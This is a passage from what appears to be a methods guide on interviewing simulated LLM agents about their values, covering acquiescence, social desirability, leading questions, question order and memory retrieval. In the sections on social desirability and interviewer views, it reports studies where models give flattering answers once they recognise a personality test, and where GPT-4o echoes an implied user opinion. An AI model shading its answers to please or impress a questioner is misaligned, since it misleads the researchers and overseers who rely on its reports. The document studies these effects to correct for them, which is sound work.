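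Both studies found that turning a choice into a statement changes the answers, and neither supports assuming that a model will be biased in the same way and to the same degree as people. Their results on negative questions also overlap slightly, since all five of Braun's models gave fewer "no" answers in English to "Don't you agree" than to "Do you agree". But relative to a neutral question, answers moved mostly towards the suggested answer in the earlier study and away from it in the later one. The studies used different generations of models and different tasks, with opinion questions in one and legal texts in the other. Legal questions often have a right answer, which a change of wording may help or hinder a model in finding, while a question like "How much does loyalty matter to you?" has no right answer. Neither study used models playing characters, so a team has to measure the bias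 of its own agents.

The usual way to do that is to pair each statement with its opposite. Suppose Ines rates her agreement from −2 to 2 with "My friends can count on me whatever happens" and, in a separate interview from the same snapshot, with "I don't owe my friends much". If a tendency to agree raises both ratings by the same amount, then

loyalty = (agreement with the statement − agreement with its opposite) / 2

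tendency to agree = (agreement with the statement + agreement with its opposite) / 2

On day 2 she averages 1.6 on the first statement and −0.8 on the second, which gives a loyalty of 1.2 and a tendency to agree of 0.4. On day 12 she averages 1.1 and −1.3. Her loyalty is still 1.2, but her tendency to agree is now −0.1. A team that asked only about the first statement would have reported that her loyalty fell by half a point.

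The calculation assumes that the model handles the two statements as true opposites, and it may not. Llama-3.3-70B rejected the first option in 62 per cent of Braun's English cases when asked whether it agreed, and in 92 per cent when asked whether it disagreed. An average of figures that far apart would mean little. A plain opposite such as "I don't owe my friends much" is probably easier for a model than a question about disagreeing, but the researcher should look at both ratings before combining them.

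Schwartz's questionnaire avoids the word "agree", but all its portraits describe people who hold the value in question, so a model that tends to answer "like me" will score higher on all ten values. His correction for each respondent's average removes this bias if it is equal across items, but it can't remove social desirability bias, which is stronger for some values than for others.

### Making one answer look better

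Social desirability bias is people's tendency to give survey answers that make them look good, for example by presenting themselves as loyal. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in models, and it grew stronger when the models saw more questions at once.

Researchers gave GPT-4 a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and stress). People generally prefer a low score on neuroticism and high scores on the other four. The researchers split the items into batches of different sizes and gave each batch to the model in a new session, so that it had no access to its earlier answers. When they increased the number of questions per prompt from one to 20, its average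 score for agreeableness rose from 3.64 to 4.41 out of 5, and its score for neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02.

The shift averaged 1.20 human standard deviations across the five traits, enough to take a person from the middle of the population to above about 88 per cent of it. For Llama 3 the shift was 0.98. The other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta shifted in the same direction, and the larger and more recent ones tended to shift further.

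Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models' ability to recognise a personality test. Shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. When the prompt said that the questions came from a Big Five survey, GPT-4's scores moved towards the desirable end even with a single question, about as far as when it saw five at once without being told. This is good evidence that recognising the test matters, but it doesn't show that a model wants to be liked, since its training text may simply contain many flattering answers to such questionnaires.

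The researchers also checked whether acquiescence was responsible. When they reversed every item, so that agreeing meant having less of the trait, the shift in GPT-4 shrank to 0.54 standard deviations. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling their order and changing the temperature made little difference. Paraphrasing an item therefore does not protect against this bias if the new wording keeps the flattering content.

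Suppose a team running a simulated town asks Ines one loyalty question on day 2 and gives her the whole questionnaire in one prompt on day 12. If her loyalty score changed as GPT-4's agreeableness score did, the longer prompt would raise it by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale, enough to hide a sizeable fall in her loyalty.

Salecha and colleagues questioned models that had no assigned character. The newer *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* comes closer to simulated agents because it had nine models answer as invented people with known, intended personality profiles. The researchers could therefore tell whether an agreeable answer fit the character or was merely flattering. On ordinary rating scales, all the models showed large social desirability effects. When the models instead made graded choices between the statements in 30 matched pairs,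 the bias was much smaller and the answers still largely recovered the intended profiles. How much accuracy was lost depended on the model.

Matching statements in this way takes work because someone first has to rate how desirable each one sounds. It is simpler to describe both ends of the scale as things a reasonable person might do: "Some people help a friend even when it costs them a week's pay. Others look after their own household first. Which are you more like?" Ines can choose the second answer without calling herself a bad friend. The description of the value should also avoid praise such as "true friend" or "never lets people down", which makes a low rating seem like an admission of fault.

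Adding a sentence that tells the model to answer honestly may not be enough. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and compared the models' questionnaire answers with the employees' own. The models' answers differed in several ways, including a narrower use of the scale, and an explicit instruction to avoid bias did not close the gap. This is only indirect evidence, because the comparison covers much more than flattering answers.

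### Letting the interviewer's view show

Training on human ratings can make a model sycophantic, meaning it tends to echo the opinions of the person it is talking to. An experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o suggests that giving the model a task can be enough to cause this, even if the interviewer doesn't state an opinion.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write an essay of about 600 words for or against the Russian leader Vladimir Putin, and then rate him. For comparison, other chats began with a statistics essay about the normal distribution. In an early pilot, the researchers told GPT-4o which essay to write. It received no new information about Putin, but rated his leadership at 5.2 out of 7 after a favourable essay, 4.0 after the statistics essay and 2.9 after a critical one.

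The researchers suspected that GPT-4o took the assignment as a sign of their opinion. Someone who insists on a positive essay presumably likes Putin, and a model that tries to please would rate him more favorably. They noted that GPT-4o also rated Putin more highly after a user called him an underrated leader. They did not directly measure what the model inferred about them, so this remains their interpretation.

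In response, the researchers added an instruction between the essay and the ratings. They told GPT-4o that an unrelated task was starting, wrote "Please do not base your answers on the prior task", and asked for its "true perceptions", based on its broad knowledge of Putin and the world. Two small pilots with 20 chats per condition, one without the instruction and one with it, allow a rough comparison. After demanded essays, the gap between the favourable and critical groups was 5.2 standard deviations without the instruction and 2.3 with it. Standard deviations here measure the spread of ratings within each group, and part of the drop came from a wider spread. The pilots were also separate runs, so the instruction may not account for the whole difference.

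Even so, 2.3 standard deviations is a very large effect, and it persisted in the main experiment, which used the instruction in all 900 chats. There the gap was 3.2 standard deviations when the prompt demanded a particular essay and 4.2 when it told GPT-4o that it could choose freely which essay to write. Lehr and colleagues see the larger effect of "chosen" essays as a sign that the model has something that functions like a human sense of self. They acknowledge that at least part of the result may have a simpler explanation, which is that a model continues the text in front of it, so a page of praise makes more praise likely. The "free choice" prompt also contained a cue, because it mentioned which kind of essay the researchers needed more of.

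Whichever side of that dispute is right, telling GPT-4o to ignore the essay did not make it answer as if the essay had never existed, so it is much safer to leave the cue out of the prompt. For Ines, that means leaving out any statement that the study is about betrayal, and any surprised follow-up such as "Even after what he did to you?" If another language model conducts the interviews, its follow-up questions will vary with her answers and may be leading, so a fixed script is better for anything the team plans to compare across waves.

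With snapshots, the team can also measure how easily a cue would change an agent's answers. They interview one copy of Ines with the neutral question, a second after the interviewer has praised loyalty, and a third after the interviewer has called it overrated. If the average scores are 4.5, 4.8 and 3.6, a single sentence can lower her score by 0.9. A cue could then account for a reported fall of 0.5, so the team would need to check closely everything the interviewers said on day 12.

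*Kernels of Selfhood* describes another precaution that applies to any comparison of wordings. The researchers ran one chat from every condition in the same account on the same day. They began doing this after noticing during the pilots that GPT-4o seemed to rate Putin lower in some accounts and on some days, perhaps because OpenAI was serving different versions of the model. A team that tests neutral and loaded wordings on different days could mistake a change in the model for an effect of the wording.

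### Asking how the agent has changed

Asking an agent that has lived through a hard winter "How has this winter changed what you care about?" assumes that something changed. The agent can report no change only by rejecting that premise. A model that tends to go along with its questioner will probably find some change to describe, and the agent's memory will always contain events that could explain it.

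A similar problem can arise when the question is part of the simulation itself, as in *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). The simulation placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a desert where water was scarce and an agent without water died. Their characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each agent had an original profile, which never changed, listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. Its current profile began as a copy that the agent could edit during reflection.

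As in Smallville, the program prompts an agent to reflect when the importance scores of its new memories add up to a set threshold. The agent receives both profiles and the most important memories, and must decide whether "who you are now should change". Ng and colleagues warn that showing the two profiles side by side may imply that change is expected.

Other parts of the wording push in the opposite direction. The prompt tells the agent to revise its identity only if experience has genuinely changed it, and adds that most reflections change nothing and that this is the expected outcome. The instructions each agent receives at the start are also mixed, saying that it may come to see things differently and revise who it is, but that most of the time nothing has shifted. Without a comparison between prompts, nobody can tell which cues had more influence.

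In a pilot of nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles. The largest group, 27 (24 per cent), concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The phrase "self-deception" does not appear in the prompts, so the agents weren't copying it, but a prompt that sets an old and a new self-description side by side encourages remarks about the difference between what someone claims to be and what they do. Ng and colleagues caution against reading these additions as self-knowledge or stable value change.

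The count also has problems. The researchers identified the theme only after reading the additions, and no independent coders checked it. The same 25 characters appeared in every run, and some had many more chances to contribute than others. Hale, a water trader, died before reflecting in six of the nine runs, but in another run he lived long enough to revise his identity five times.

In a separate experiment, Ng and colleagues varied the threshold for reflection. They ran each setting once, for 40 time steps, with all 25 agents.

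| Threshold | Agents that revised their identity | Average time step of first revision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 |

At a lower threshold, an agent reaches the question sooner and can receive it more often. Because the threshold controls how many opportunities agents had to announce a change, their values were not necessarily five times as changeable at 40 as at 150. Eight revisions among 75 agent histories are also too few to show much about whether the threshold affects what the changes are. Ruthless characters gained two boundaries protecting other people at thresholds of 40 and 80, and none at 150.

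Ruthless characters adding rules against harming others is the sort of drift that social desirability could produce. Ng and colleagues list several possible causes: the scarcity of water, the side-by-side profiles, the desert setting with its familiar moral themes, and the training that makes models helpful and harmless. They had not yet run the controls that would help to separate them:

- agents with no assigned character, to show what the model and setting produce on their own;
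- a world with plenty of water, to show how often profiles change without pressure;
- a reflection prompt without the original profile, to test the effect of the comparison;
- more runs of each condition, to show how much results vary by chance.

The threshold experiment in MicroVerse has one feature worth copying. The program saved every agent's current profile at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent had just revised it. Saving a profile requires no question, so measuring added nothing to the agent's prompt. Wording is still a problem in the reflection step, where the profile revisions originate.

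The simplest way to avoid suggesting a change is to ask how things are now, in the same words at every wave, and have the researcher compare the answers. If a team also wants the agent's own account of what changed, it can ask a separate copy after the main measurements and offer "no change" as an ordinary answer: "Compared with the autumn, do your friends matter more to you, less, or about the same?" The order of "more" and "less" should alternate between copies.

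The team can also ask the loaded question of agents that haven't experienced any of the winter's events. It takes snapshots of the residents from the first day of winter, before those events, sets the date in the prompt to the last day, and asks how the winter has changed what they care about. If 40 of the 100 residents describe a change, the question alone can produce that many reports, so 45 such reports from residents who did live through the winter would be very weak evidence that the season changed anyone.

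## Ordering the questions within one interview

In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton, then president, was honest and trustworthy, and whether his vice-president, Al Gore, was. Half of the respondents got the Clinton question first and half got the Gore question first. Kang opens *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* with the results:

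| | Rated honest when the question came first | Rated honest when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

The gap between the two men was 18 points when each was asked about first but only 3 points when each was asked about second. This is a question-order effect, in which earlier questions and answers change the answer to a later one. Reversing the answer options can reduce option-order effects but doesn't address question-order effects.

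Simulated agents are open to the same effect by a very direct route. When Ines answers several questions in one session, each answer becomes part of the text that the model continues. Her second answer is a draw from

P(second answer | description, memories, first question, first answer, second question)

so what she has just said about her friends can affect her next answer in the same way as a memory of the stolen tools.

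### How one answer moves the next

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) isolated the effect of a model's first answer on its second by choosing the first answer for it. The experiment covered 22 open-weight models and 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians. Each subject had six yes/no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is dangerous. Pairing each subject's questions in both orders gave 3,600 question pairs. Armstrong instructed each model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey, inserted either "Yes" or "No" as its answer to the first question, and then measured the probabilities of its answer to the second. The two versions of each conversation differed only in that inserted word, so any difference in the second answer came from it.

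Armstrong measured the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50 per cent chance of Yes, and log-odds of 1 mean about 73 per cent. The coupling of a question pair is

coupling = log-odds of Yes after an inserted Yes − log-odds of Yes after an inserted No

A positive coupling means the next answer moves in the same direction as the inserted one, and a negative coupling means it moves in the opposite direction.

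In 21 of the 22 models, switching the inserted answer changed the chance of a Yes to the next question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points, regardless of direction. The exception was the very small Qwen3-0.6B, where the average change was 71 points.

The direction was less predictable than the size. In 15 of the 19 models with instruction training, most pairs had a negative coupling. A negative coupling is not necessarily an error, since someone who has just called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. Value questionnaires also contain competing values, such as achievement and benevolence, and an agent that has just rated one highly might rate the other lower than if it had been asked about that one alone.

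Armstrong then looked for the cause inside the models. A model's internal state at each word is a list of thousands of numbers. For each question, Armstrong subtracted the state after an inserted No from the state after an inserted Yes. The more similar the resulting differences were for two questions, the more positive the questions' coupling tended to be, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model.

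The arrows also had much in common across subjects. Armstrong averaged them into one shared direction and erased each model's movement along it in the middle or later stages of the computation, which left at most 17 per cent of the coupling. Erasing a random direction left at least 75 per cent in the instruction-trained models. It seems that a model keeps a general trace of having said Yes or No, and that this trace affects its later answers to quite different questions about the same subject.

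The trace's effect on a later answer depends on the rest of the computation. In one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing the system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation) reversed the effect. The share of pairs with a positive coupling was 12 per cent when the model answered as a survey respondent and 81 per cent when it answered as a helpful assistant. The arrows still predicted which pairs had the more positive couplings, but the components that respond to the trace had changed the sign of their response. Armstrong compared the two prompts in six models, and the other five processed the trace in similar ways under both.

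The reversal in one of six models makes a fixed question order look less safe. An agent's prompt changes between waves as new memories are added, and sometimes the program also rewrites the agent's description. A Yes about friends might therefore affect the next answer differently on day 2 than on day 12. However, Armstrong's respondents had no character or history, and they gave only yes/no answers, the first of which was chosen for them. Ratings on a six-point scale may behave differently.

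Erasing the shared direction isn't a practical fix because it requires access to the model's internals and, in two models, it reversed more than a third of the answers to questions asked on their own.

### How a real change spreads to another value

Suppose the interviewers ask all 100 residents of Ines's town two yes/no questions in one session, always in this order: "Would you drop your work to help a friend?" and "Is it important to you to keep up the harbour's old customs?" If the coupling is 1, the log-odds of a Yes about customs are +0.5 (a 62 per cent chance) after a Yes about friends and −0.5 (38 per cent) after a No.

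Between the two waves, a series of thefts lowers the share who say Yes about friends from 80 to 20 per cent. Nothing happens that bears on the customs. The share who say Yes about customs is nevertheless

day 2: 0.80 × 0.62 + 0.20 × 0.38 = 0.57

day 12: 0.20 × 0.62 + 0.80 × 0.38 = 0.43

A team would report that betrayal weakens both loyalty and tradition, although only the answers about friends reflect the thefts. Keeping the wording, format and order identical at both waves did not prevent this error. With a coupling of −1, the same thefts would have appeared to strengthen tradition, from 43 to 57 per cent.

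The size of the false change is easy to calculate for two yes/no questions:

false change = change in the share of Yes to the earlier question × gap in the later answer

Here that is 60 points × 0.24, or about 15 points before rounding. The effect in this example is fairly large. With a gap of 10 points, which is more typical of Armstrong's models, and a fall from 80 to 60 per cent in the answers about friends, the customs figure would fall by only 2 points.

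Asking half of the residents about customs first reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In an example where 50 per cent say Yes about customs at both waves when that question comes first, the average over the two orders still falls between waves, from about 54 to about 46 per cent. Only the answers given before hearing about friends show that nothing changed. With snapshots, the team can get such an answer from every resident by asking a fresh copy the customs question.

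The same comparison helps when the thefts themselves might have affected tradition. If the customs figure also falls among the fresh copies, the earlier answer about friends can't be the reason.

### The QQ equality

Human order effects follow a regularity that Kang turns into a test for language models. Take two yes/no questions, A and B, and ask them in both orders. The QQ equality states that the share of respondents who say Yes to one question and No to the other is the same in either order. If P_AB is the probability when A comes first and P_BA is the probability when B comes first, then

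P_AB(A yes, B no) + P_AB(A no, B yes) = P_BA(A yes, B no) + P_BA(A no, B yes)

The QQ ("quantum question") equality comes from a theory of judgement that uses mathematics from quantum physics. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the two sides of the equality were 0.221 and 0.225, even though the ratings moved by up to 8 points. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a close match between the two sides across 72 datasets, mostly from national surveys.

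A much simpler process gives the same result. Suppose that respondents repeat their previous answer with probability r and otherwise answer the new question afresh. Let a and b be the chances of a Yes to A and to B when each comes first. Then

P(answers differ) = (1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

Swapping a and b leaves this unchanged, so the equality holds exactly. With r at 0.4, the rule turns Gallup's first-place ratings of 50 and 68 per cent into second-place ratings of 57 and 61, close to the actual 57 and 60. Wang and colleagues rejected such a rule as a general account of human order effects because the shifts in other polls did not follow the pattern it predicts. But since the rule satisfies the equality, passing the test is not enough to establish how earlier answers affect later ones.

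A failure of the equality can be more informative. If respondents repeat a Yes with probability r_yes and a No with probability r_no, the two sides differ by (r_no − r_yes) × (a − b). A tendency to repeat Yes more readily than No would therefore break the equality whenever one question gets more Yes answers than the other.

Kang tried the test on only one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the one whose coupling reversed with the prompt. Kang used 18 question pairs: 10 from old surveys, 3 with the names swapped in case the model had memorised published results, and 5 new ones. For each pair, Kang read the probabilities of the first answer, inserted each possible answer in turn, and read the probabilities of the second.

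The model's answer probabilities were too extreme for the results to mean much. Kang counts a pair as saturated if one answer has a probability above 99 per cent in more than half of the readings, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. When the model played a survey respondent in a particular year, 7 of the 8 usable pairs were saturated. At such extreme probabilities, changing the question order usually either does nothing or flips an answer completely. Whether the equality holds then depends on which answers happen to flip, and very different processes produce the same result.

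One pair of questions from an old survey passed the test perfectly, although their order moved each answer by 39 percentage points. When question B came first, the model always said No to both. When question A came first, it said Yes to both 39 per cent of the time and No to both otherwise. The pair passed because the two answers never differed from each other in either order. The 39 per cent was an average over two ways of labelling the answer options A and B, which separately gave about 68 and 9 per cent. Swapping the labels changed the verdict for 4 of the 13 pairs with such labels.

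Armstrong's results suggest that this certainty is common, at least for short yes/no questions. In about two thirds of Armstrong's test pairs, the instruction-trained models would have given their second answer with at least 99 per cent probability if asked the second question alone. The average shifts of 6 to 22 points therefore probably combine many answers that hardly moved with some that flipped.

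Individual people can be just as certain. Answers in a human survey vary because people differ, whereas questioning one model repeatedly with one prompt is more like questioning the same person repeatedly. A town of 100 different characters is closer to a human sample, and Kang suggests using groups of personas for this reason. But failures in opposite directions can cancel out in the town's average, so the team would also have to look at individual agents.

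For most interview teams, a direct comparison is more useful than the QQ equality. They can ask one copy of each agent the customs question first and another copy the same question second, then report the difference between their answers. If nearly every agent is certain of its answer, a graded scale may show shifts that don't appear in yes/no answers.

### An order experiment with Korean personas

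Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, tested the effect of question order in a full questionnaire. They had language models answer as invented Koreans, each with an age, a job, a region and a short life story, and asked each persona which digital services it used. These personas resemble agents with a fixed description but no stored events. Each persona answered the whole questionnaire in a single model call.

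In the order experiment, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 36 questions four times as each of 1,141 personas. Three passes used the same fixed question order, and the other used a separate random order for each persona. The table compares the first fixed-order pass with the random-order pass. It also shows how many personas changed their answer between two fixed-order passes, and how many did so between a fixed-order pass and the random-order pass.

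| Service | Users, fixed order | Users, random order | Changed between fixed passes | Changed under random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos | 33.4% | 60.1% | 13.6% | 32.1% |
| Paid subscriptions | 40.1% | 49.8% | 11.3% | 14.7% |
| Generative AI | 41.1% | 46.9% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| Social networks | 49.5% | 53.2% | 7.1% | 10.5% |
| Video streaming | 64.1% | 62.7% | 6.2% | 10.3% |

The repeated fixed passes make this experiment convincing. They show that up to 14 per cent of personas change an answer even when the interview is identical, so only the excess over that is evidence of an order effect. The excess is large for short videos, where the overall rate rose by 26.7 points, whereas no rate differed by more than 2.8 points between any two fixed passes.

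For streaming, by contrast, the overall rate barely moved, but 10 per cent of personas changed their answer, compared with 6 per cent between fixed passes. The average for Ines's town could therefore stay stable even if Ines's own answer changed.

The questionnaire also included attitude questions on five-point scales, which are closer to value ratings. Their average scores rose by 0.05 to 0.30 when Kim and Cho mixed them in with the yes/no questions. A team that reorganised its questionnaire between waves could easily mistake a rise of 0.3 for a small change in values.

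The question about short videos also had a wording problem. It called them a "short-form OTT service", and in Korea "OTT" suggests subscription services such as Netflix. In a separate test that kept the original question order, Kim and Cho replaced the term with YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok. The share of Gemini's personas who said they watched short videos rose from 31.6 to 76.8 per cent. For EXAONE, a Korean model, it rose from 52.9 to 81.3 per cent, although EXAONE gave so many invalid replies that the true effect could be as small as 11 percentage points.

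The two tests can't show that wording matters more than order, because the order test counted only personas who had said they stream video, while the wording test counted everyone. Kim and Cho also didn't try the clearer wording in random order. In the fixed order, the question came just after the ones about streaming and YouTube, and they suspect this contributed to the low figure. If so, part of the order effect may have come from the model using the earlier questions to interpret an unclear term. The word "friends" could have the same problem in a loyalty item that follows a question about the man who sold Ines's tools.

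When a study measures change over time, differences in question order add to each agent's apparent change if the program draws a new random order for every agent at every wave. Giving each agent its own random order and keeping it at every wave avoids this, and the order still varies across the town.

### Models that react little to order

Question order affects some models much more than others. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave four models a 120-item personality test with the items in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating through the five traits. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo changed little, while those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait.

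A model's answers can be stable across question orders and still depend heavily on its earlier answers. The two GPT models had the largest changes in personality profile when Sandhan and colleagues moved from separate calls to one long session. Their answers were stable across orders within a session but differed from those they gave to the same items in separate calls.

Another experiment tested the influence of earlier answers by rewriting the conversation so that the model appeared to have chosen the middle option every time. Without this change, the models chose the middle option for only two or three of the 120 items. With it, the GPT models chose it for 30 to 35 items, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it for all of them. A history of 100 identical answers is extreme, but the result shows that a model can copy the pattern of its earlier answers with little regard to the question.

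In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2024), Huang, Jiao and colleagues gave a 44-item personality test to GPT-3.5-Turbo and three other models under 2,500 combinations of instructions, item wording, language, answer labels and option order. They shuffled the items each time and presented 17 to 27 at once. GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores for the five traits varied less than people's, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people.

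Huang and colleagues shuffled the items in every setting, so they couldn't separate the effect of order from everything else. Any such effect is included in the spread of 0.3 to 0.4, which is encouraging, but each trait score averages 8 to 10 items, so shifts in single items could cancel out. The differences between people are also a generous standard. A spread of 0.3 is small for telling people apart, but it would obscure a change of 0.2 in one agent. The test also measured the models' default personalities, not those of characters with a history.

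All the models in these two studies are now old, and Kim and Cho found large order effects in a much newer one. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that newer or larger models are safe from these effects, so a team has to test the model it uses with its own agents and questions.

### One long questionnaire, short pages or separate calls

A team giving a 40-item questionnaire to 100 residents can ask each resident all the items in one call, split them into pages of five, or ask each item in a separate call to a fresh copy of the resident.

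| Layout | Calls per wave | Earlier answers that can affect an item | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long questionnaire | 100 | Up to 39 | A change in one answer can spread through the rest |
| Pages of five | 800 | Up to 4 | Items on the same page still affect each other |
| Separate calls | 4,000 | None | More expensive, and answers may contradict each other |

Salecha and colleagues found that models gave more flattering answers when they saw more questions at once, so long questionnaires have a drawback besides order effects. If a program asks for all the answers together, the model can also see later questions before it answers earlier ones. Putting the loyalty item first would then keep earlier answers from affecting it, but the mention of betrayal in item 12 could still affect it.

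The usual argument for asking all the questions in one session is that it makes the answers more consistent with one another. Sandhan and colleagues found some support for this. When they changed the order of the answer options, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer in all three versions for 45 per cent of items if each question was asked in a separate call, and for 91 per cent if the questions were asked in one session. They attribute such gains to the earlier questions and answers, which act as worked examples for the later ones. But when they changed the wording of the instructions, the figure was 53 per cent in separate calls and only 33 per cent in one session. Different instructions may have led to different early answers, which the later answers then followed.

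An answer that agrees with earlier ones isn't necessarily more faithful to the character. Sandhan and colleagues tested this on 32 fictional characters, including some from Harry Potter, whose personalities human judges had rated. For GPT-4-Turbo, asking the questions in one session raised the share of items with identical answers in three runs from 35 to 48 per cent. The average error against the human ratings fell only from 6.67 to 6.42, compared with 8.21 for random answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo improved slightly more.

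For values, the character description seems to matter more than asking the questions in a single session. In the main experiment by Rozen and colleagues, a single session was not enough to make the answers fit together. They mapped each model's values, placing values that tend to go together close to each other, and measured the map's distance from the human one, with 0 being a perfect match. For GPT-4 at a temperature of zero, the distance was 0.92 with plain instructions, 0.32 when the prompt gave the respondent a name, and 0.23 when the prompt named something the person valued.

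The sentence about one value worked because it affected the scores for all the other values. Models gave high scores to values next to that value on Schwartz's circle and low scores to values on the opposite side. Such a sentence can go into every call, so asking each question in a separate call should preserve much of this coherence.

Rozen and colleagues also compared showing two Llama models all the items at once with showing the items one after another, and neither layout was consistently better. When the prompt named a value, the larger model's distance from the human map was 0.10 with the items together and 0.14 in sequence. When the prompt gave a short invented life story, the distance was about 0.4 together and 0.2 in sequence. The smaller model, given a life story, did slightly better with the items together.

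Separate calls also make it clearer where a link between two values comes from. When two copies of Ines answer from the same snapshot, their answers are independent draws:

P(Yes about friends and Yes about customs) = P(Yes about friends) × P(Yes about customs)

If an interviewer asks each question in a separate call and simulated residents who value friends also tend to value customs, the correlation must come from differences between their descriptions and memories. In a single session, some of it may come from earlier answers influencing later ones. A human-like pattern of values in one long questionnaire is therefore weaker evidence of a coherent character than the same pattern in separate calls.

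Independent answers will sometimes contradict each other. One copy of Ines may rate loyalty to friends as a 6, while another rates devotion to people close to her as a 2. This may happen because nothing in her description or memories establishes how loyal she is, rather than because the method is faulty. Asking one copy both questions in a single session would hide this, because the first answer would influence the second.

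Asking each question separately takes more calls, but it can still be inexpensive. Kim and Cho paid about 25 dollars for roughly 8,000 Gemini interviews of up to 36 questions each. Separate calls would have cost at most 36 times as much, or about 11 dollars per 100 personas. Agents with long memories cost more, because every call includes their memories.

Separate calls are therefore the best default for the values that a study makes claims about. A question that refers to an earlier answer, such as "Why did you choose that?", still needs a session. Short pages are a reasonable compromise for the other questions, as long as page size stays the same at every wave and no page puts a value item after a question about the events under study.

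Four orders are enough to balance four items on a page: ABCD, BDAC, CADB and DCBA. Each item appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the others once. The team can run all four orders from the same snapshot and compare an item's average in first place with its average in later places. If loyalty averages 4.5 in first place and 4.1 after other items, an apparent fall of 0.4 between waves is no larger than the effect of moving the question down the page.

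## How memory carries questions from one interview to the next

Asking each question in a separate call stops one answer from affecting the next within a wave. But a question can still influence the results through the agent's memory. The question's wording helps determine which memories go into the prompt, and if the program stores the interview in memory, the interview can shape what the agent says and does later.

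### The question selects the memories

*Lyfe Agents* (Kaiya, Naim and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method for interviewing agents with stored memories. The program stores each memory with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and it compares these numbers to find relevant memories. Before an interview, it selects the 15 memories closest in meaning to the first question, and a language model summarizes them as a description of the agent's situation. The agent answers from this summary, which the program updates between questions. The first question therefore affects the whole interview. If it is about work, the agent answers a later question about friends from a summary that began with memories about work.

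The researchers asked each question three times and treated consistent answers as more resilient beliefs. But an agent will retrieve much the same memories each time it hears the same question, so repetition can't show whether another wording would have brought up different ones. Three repeats are also too few to measure sampling noise well. An agent that gives one answer 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent of the time will give three identical answers in 37 per cent of cases.

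Kaiya and colleagues interviewed the agents before and after each simulation to measure changes of mind. In one scenario, eight students were deciding which school club to join. Lorenzo's goal was to start an anime club, but he chose it in only one of his three interviews beforehand. He often named a "Sakuramachi club" instead, after the town, which the researchers attributed to other cultural interests in his backstory. After six runs of the simulation, he chose anime in 78 per cent of interviews. His commitment may have grown, or the word "club" may have matched his memories of those other interests at first and many conversations about anime later.

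Two other students, Fatima and Aaliyah, had no memories that mentioned anime or soccer at the start. The researchers counted their early answers as indecisive, a category that included naming any other club. Afterwards, both students chose anime or soccer in more than half of their interviews, partly because they had learned that the two clubs existed.

A numerical example shows the effect of wording. Suppose Ines's program scores memories as Smallville did, by adding up recency, importance and relevance, and her prompt has room for only two memories. On day 12, the team is choosing between "How important is it to you to be loyal to your friends?" and "How important is it to you to be fair to your friends?"

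| Memory | Recency + importance | Relevance to "loyal" | Total | Relevance to "fair" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend sold the tools he had borrowed | 1.5 | 0.9 | **2.4** | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Maria stayed up all night to help with a broken engine | 1.1 | 0.8 | **1.9** | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| The ferry company paid a friend more for the same job | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | **2.2** |
| The repair crew split a storm bonus equally | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | **1.8** |

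The loyalty question brings up Ines's memories of the stolen tools and the night with the engine. The fairness question brings up two memories about pay, so the prompt doesn't include the theft, which is the event under study. If the team had asked about loyalty on day 2 and fairness on day 12, it might have concluded that the theft had no effect on Ines.

The team can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the memories by saving the memories selected for each question and swapping them. Suppose Ines averages 3.4 on the loyalty question and 4.3 on the fairness question. When the team asks the fairness question with the memories selected for the loyalty question, she averages 3.6. The wording then accounts for 0.2 of the gap and the memories for 0.7. The opposite swap is also worth running because it may give a different split.

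A team that wants to compare several wordings can also use one fixed search phrase, such as "Ines and her friends", to select the memories for all of them. This removes the differences in retrieval, but the researcher then decides which part of the agent's past is used. Either way, it helps to save the list of retrieved memories with every answer. Kaiya and colleagues tracked how a witness's testimony spread in a murder mystery and found that it could be lost at every step, including when an agent had stored it but the program didn't retrieve it in the interview.

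### When the agent remembers the last interview

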